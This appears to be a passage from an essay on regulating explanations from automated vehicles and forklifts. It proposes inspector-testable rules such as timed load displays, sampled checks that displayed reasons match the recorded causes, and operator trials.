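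Control should come first, because it protects a driver even when the explanation is wrong or missing. The law could still reasonably require reasons when there is time to give them, such as when a car announces a lane change several seconds ahead or a forklift has refused a load. It shouldn't require a reason for an emergency stop, at least until the vehicle is standing still.

### A requirement that an inspector could test

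The phrase "in a comprehensible manner" is hard to enforce because an inspector and a manufacturer can disagree indefinitely about what counts as comprehensible. A more precise rule for forklifts might read: "Within two seconds of refusing a lift, the truck shall display the measured load, the limit and the quantity that set the limit." An inspector could check this with a stopwatch and a known weight.

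The inspector would need a different test for faithfulness, such as triggering 100 stops in varied conditions and comparing each displayed reason with the recorded cause. If all 100 matched, and the stops were independent and typical of real use, the inspector could be 95% confident that the true mismatch rate was below about 3%. This would work well for systems with fixed rules. A learned detector's log may contain only "person detected", so the inspector would also have to change the scene, for instance by removing the jacket from its hook, and see whether the truck still stopped.

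Neither test shows whether the message helps anyone. Finding out would require a trial with both correct and incorrect refusals. A rule could then set a minimum difference between how often operators accept the correct refusals and how often they accept the incorrect ones.

Such trials cost money, and a small manufacturer can't repeat them for every change of wording. Regulators could reserve them for new types of message and rely on timing tests and logs for the rest. They would also have to allow for explanations that are correct but unwelcome, since an operator under time pressure may object when the truck won't lift a load, whatever the display shows.
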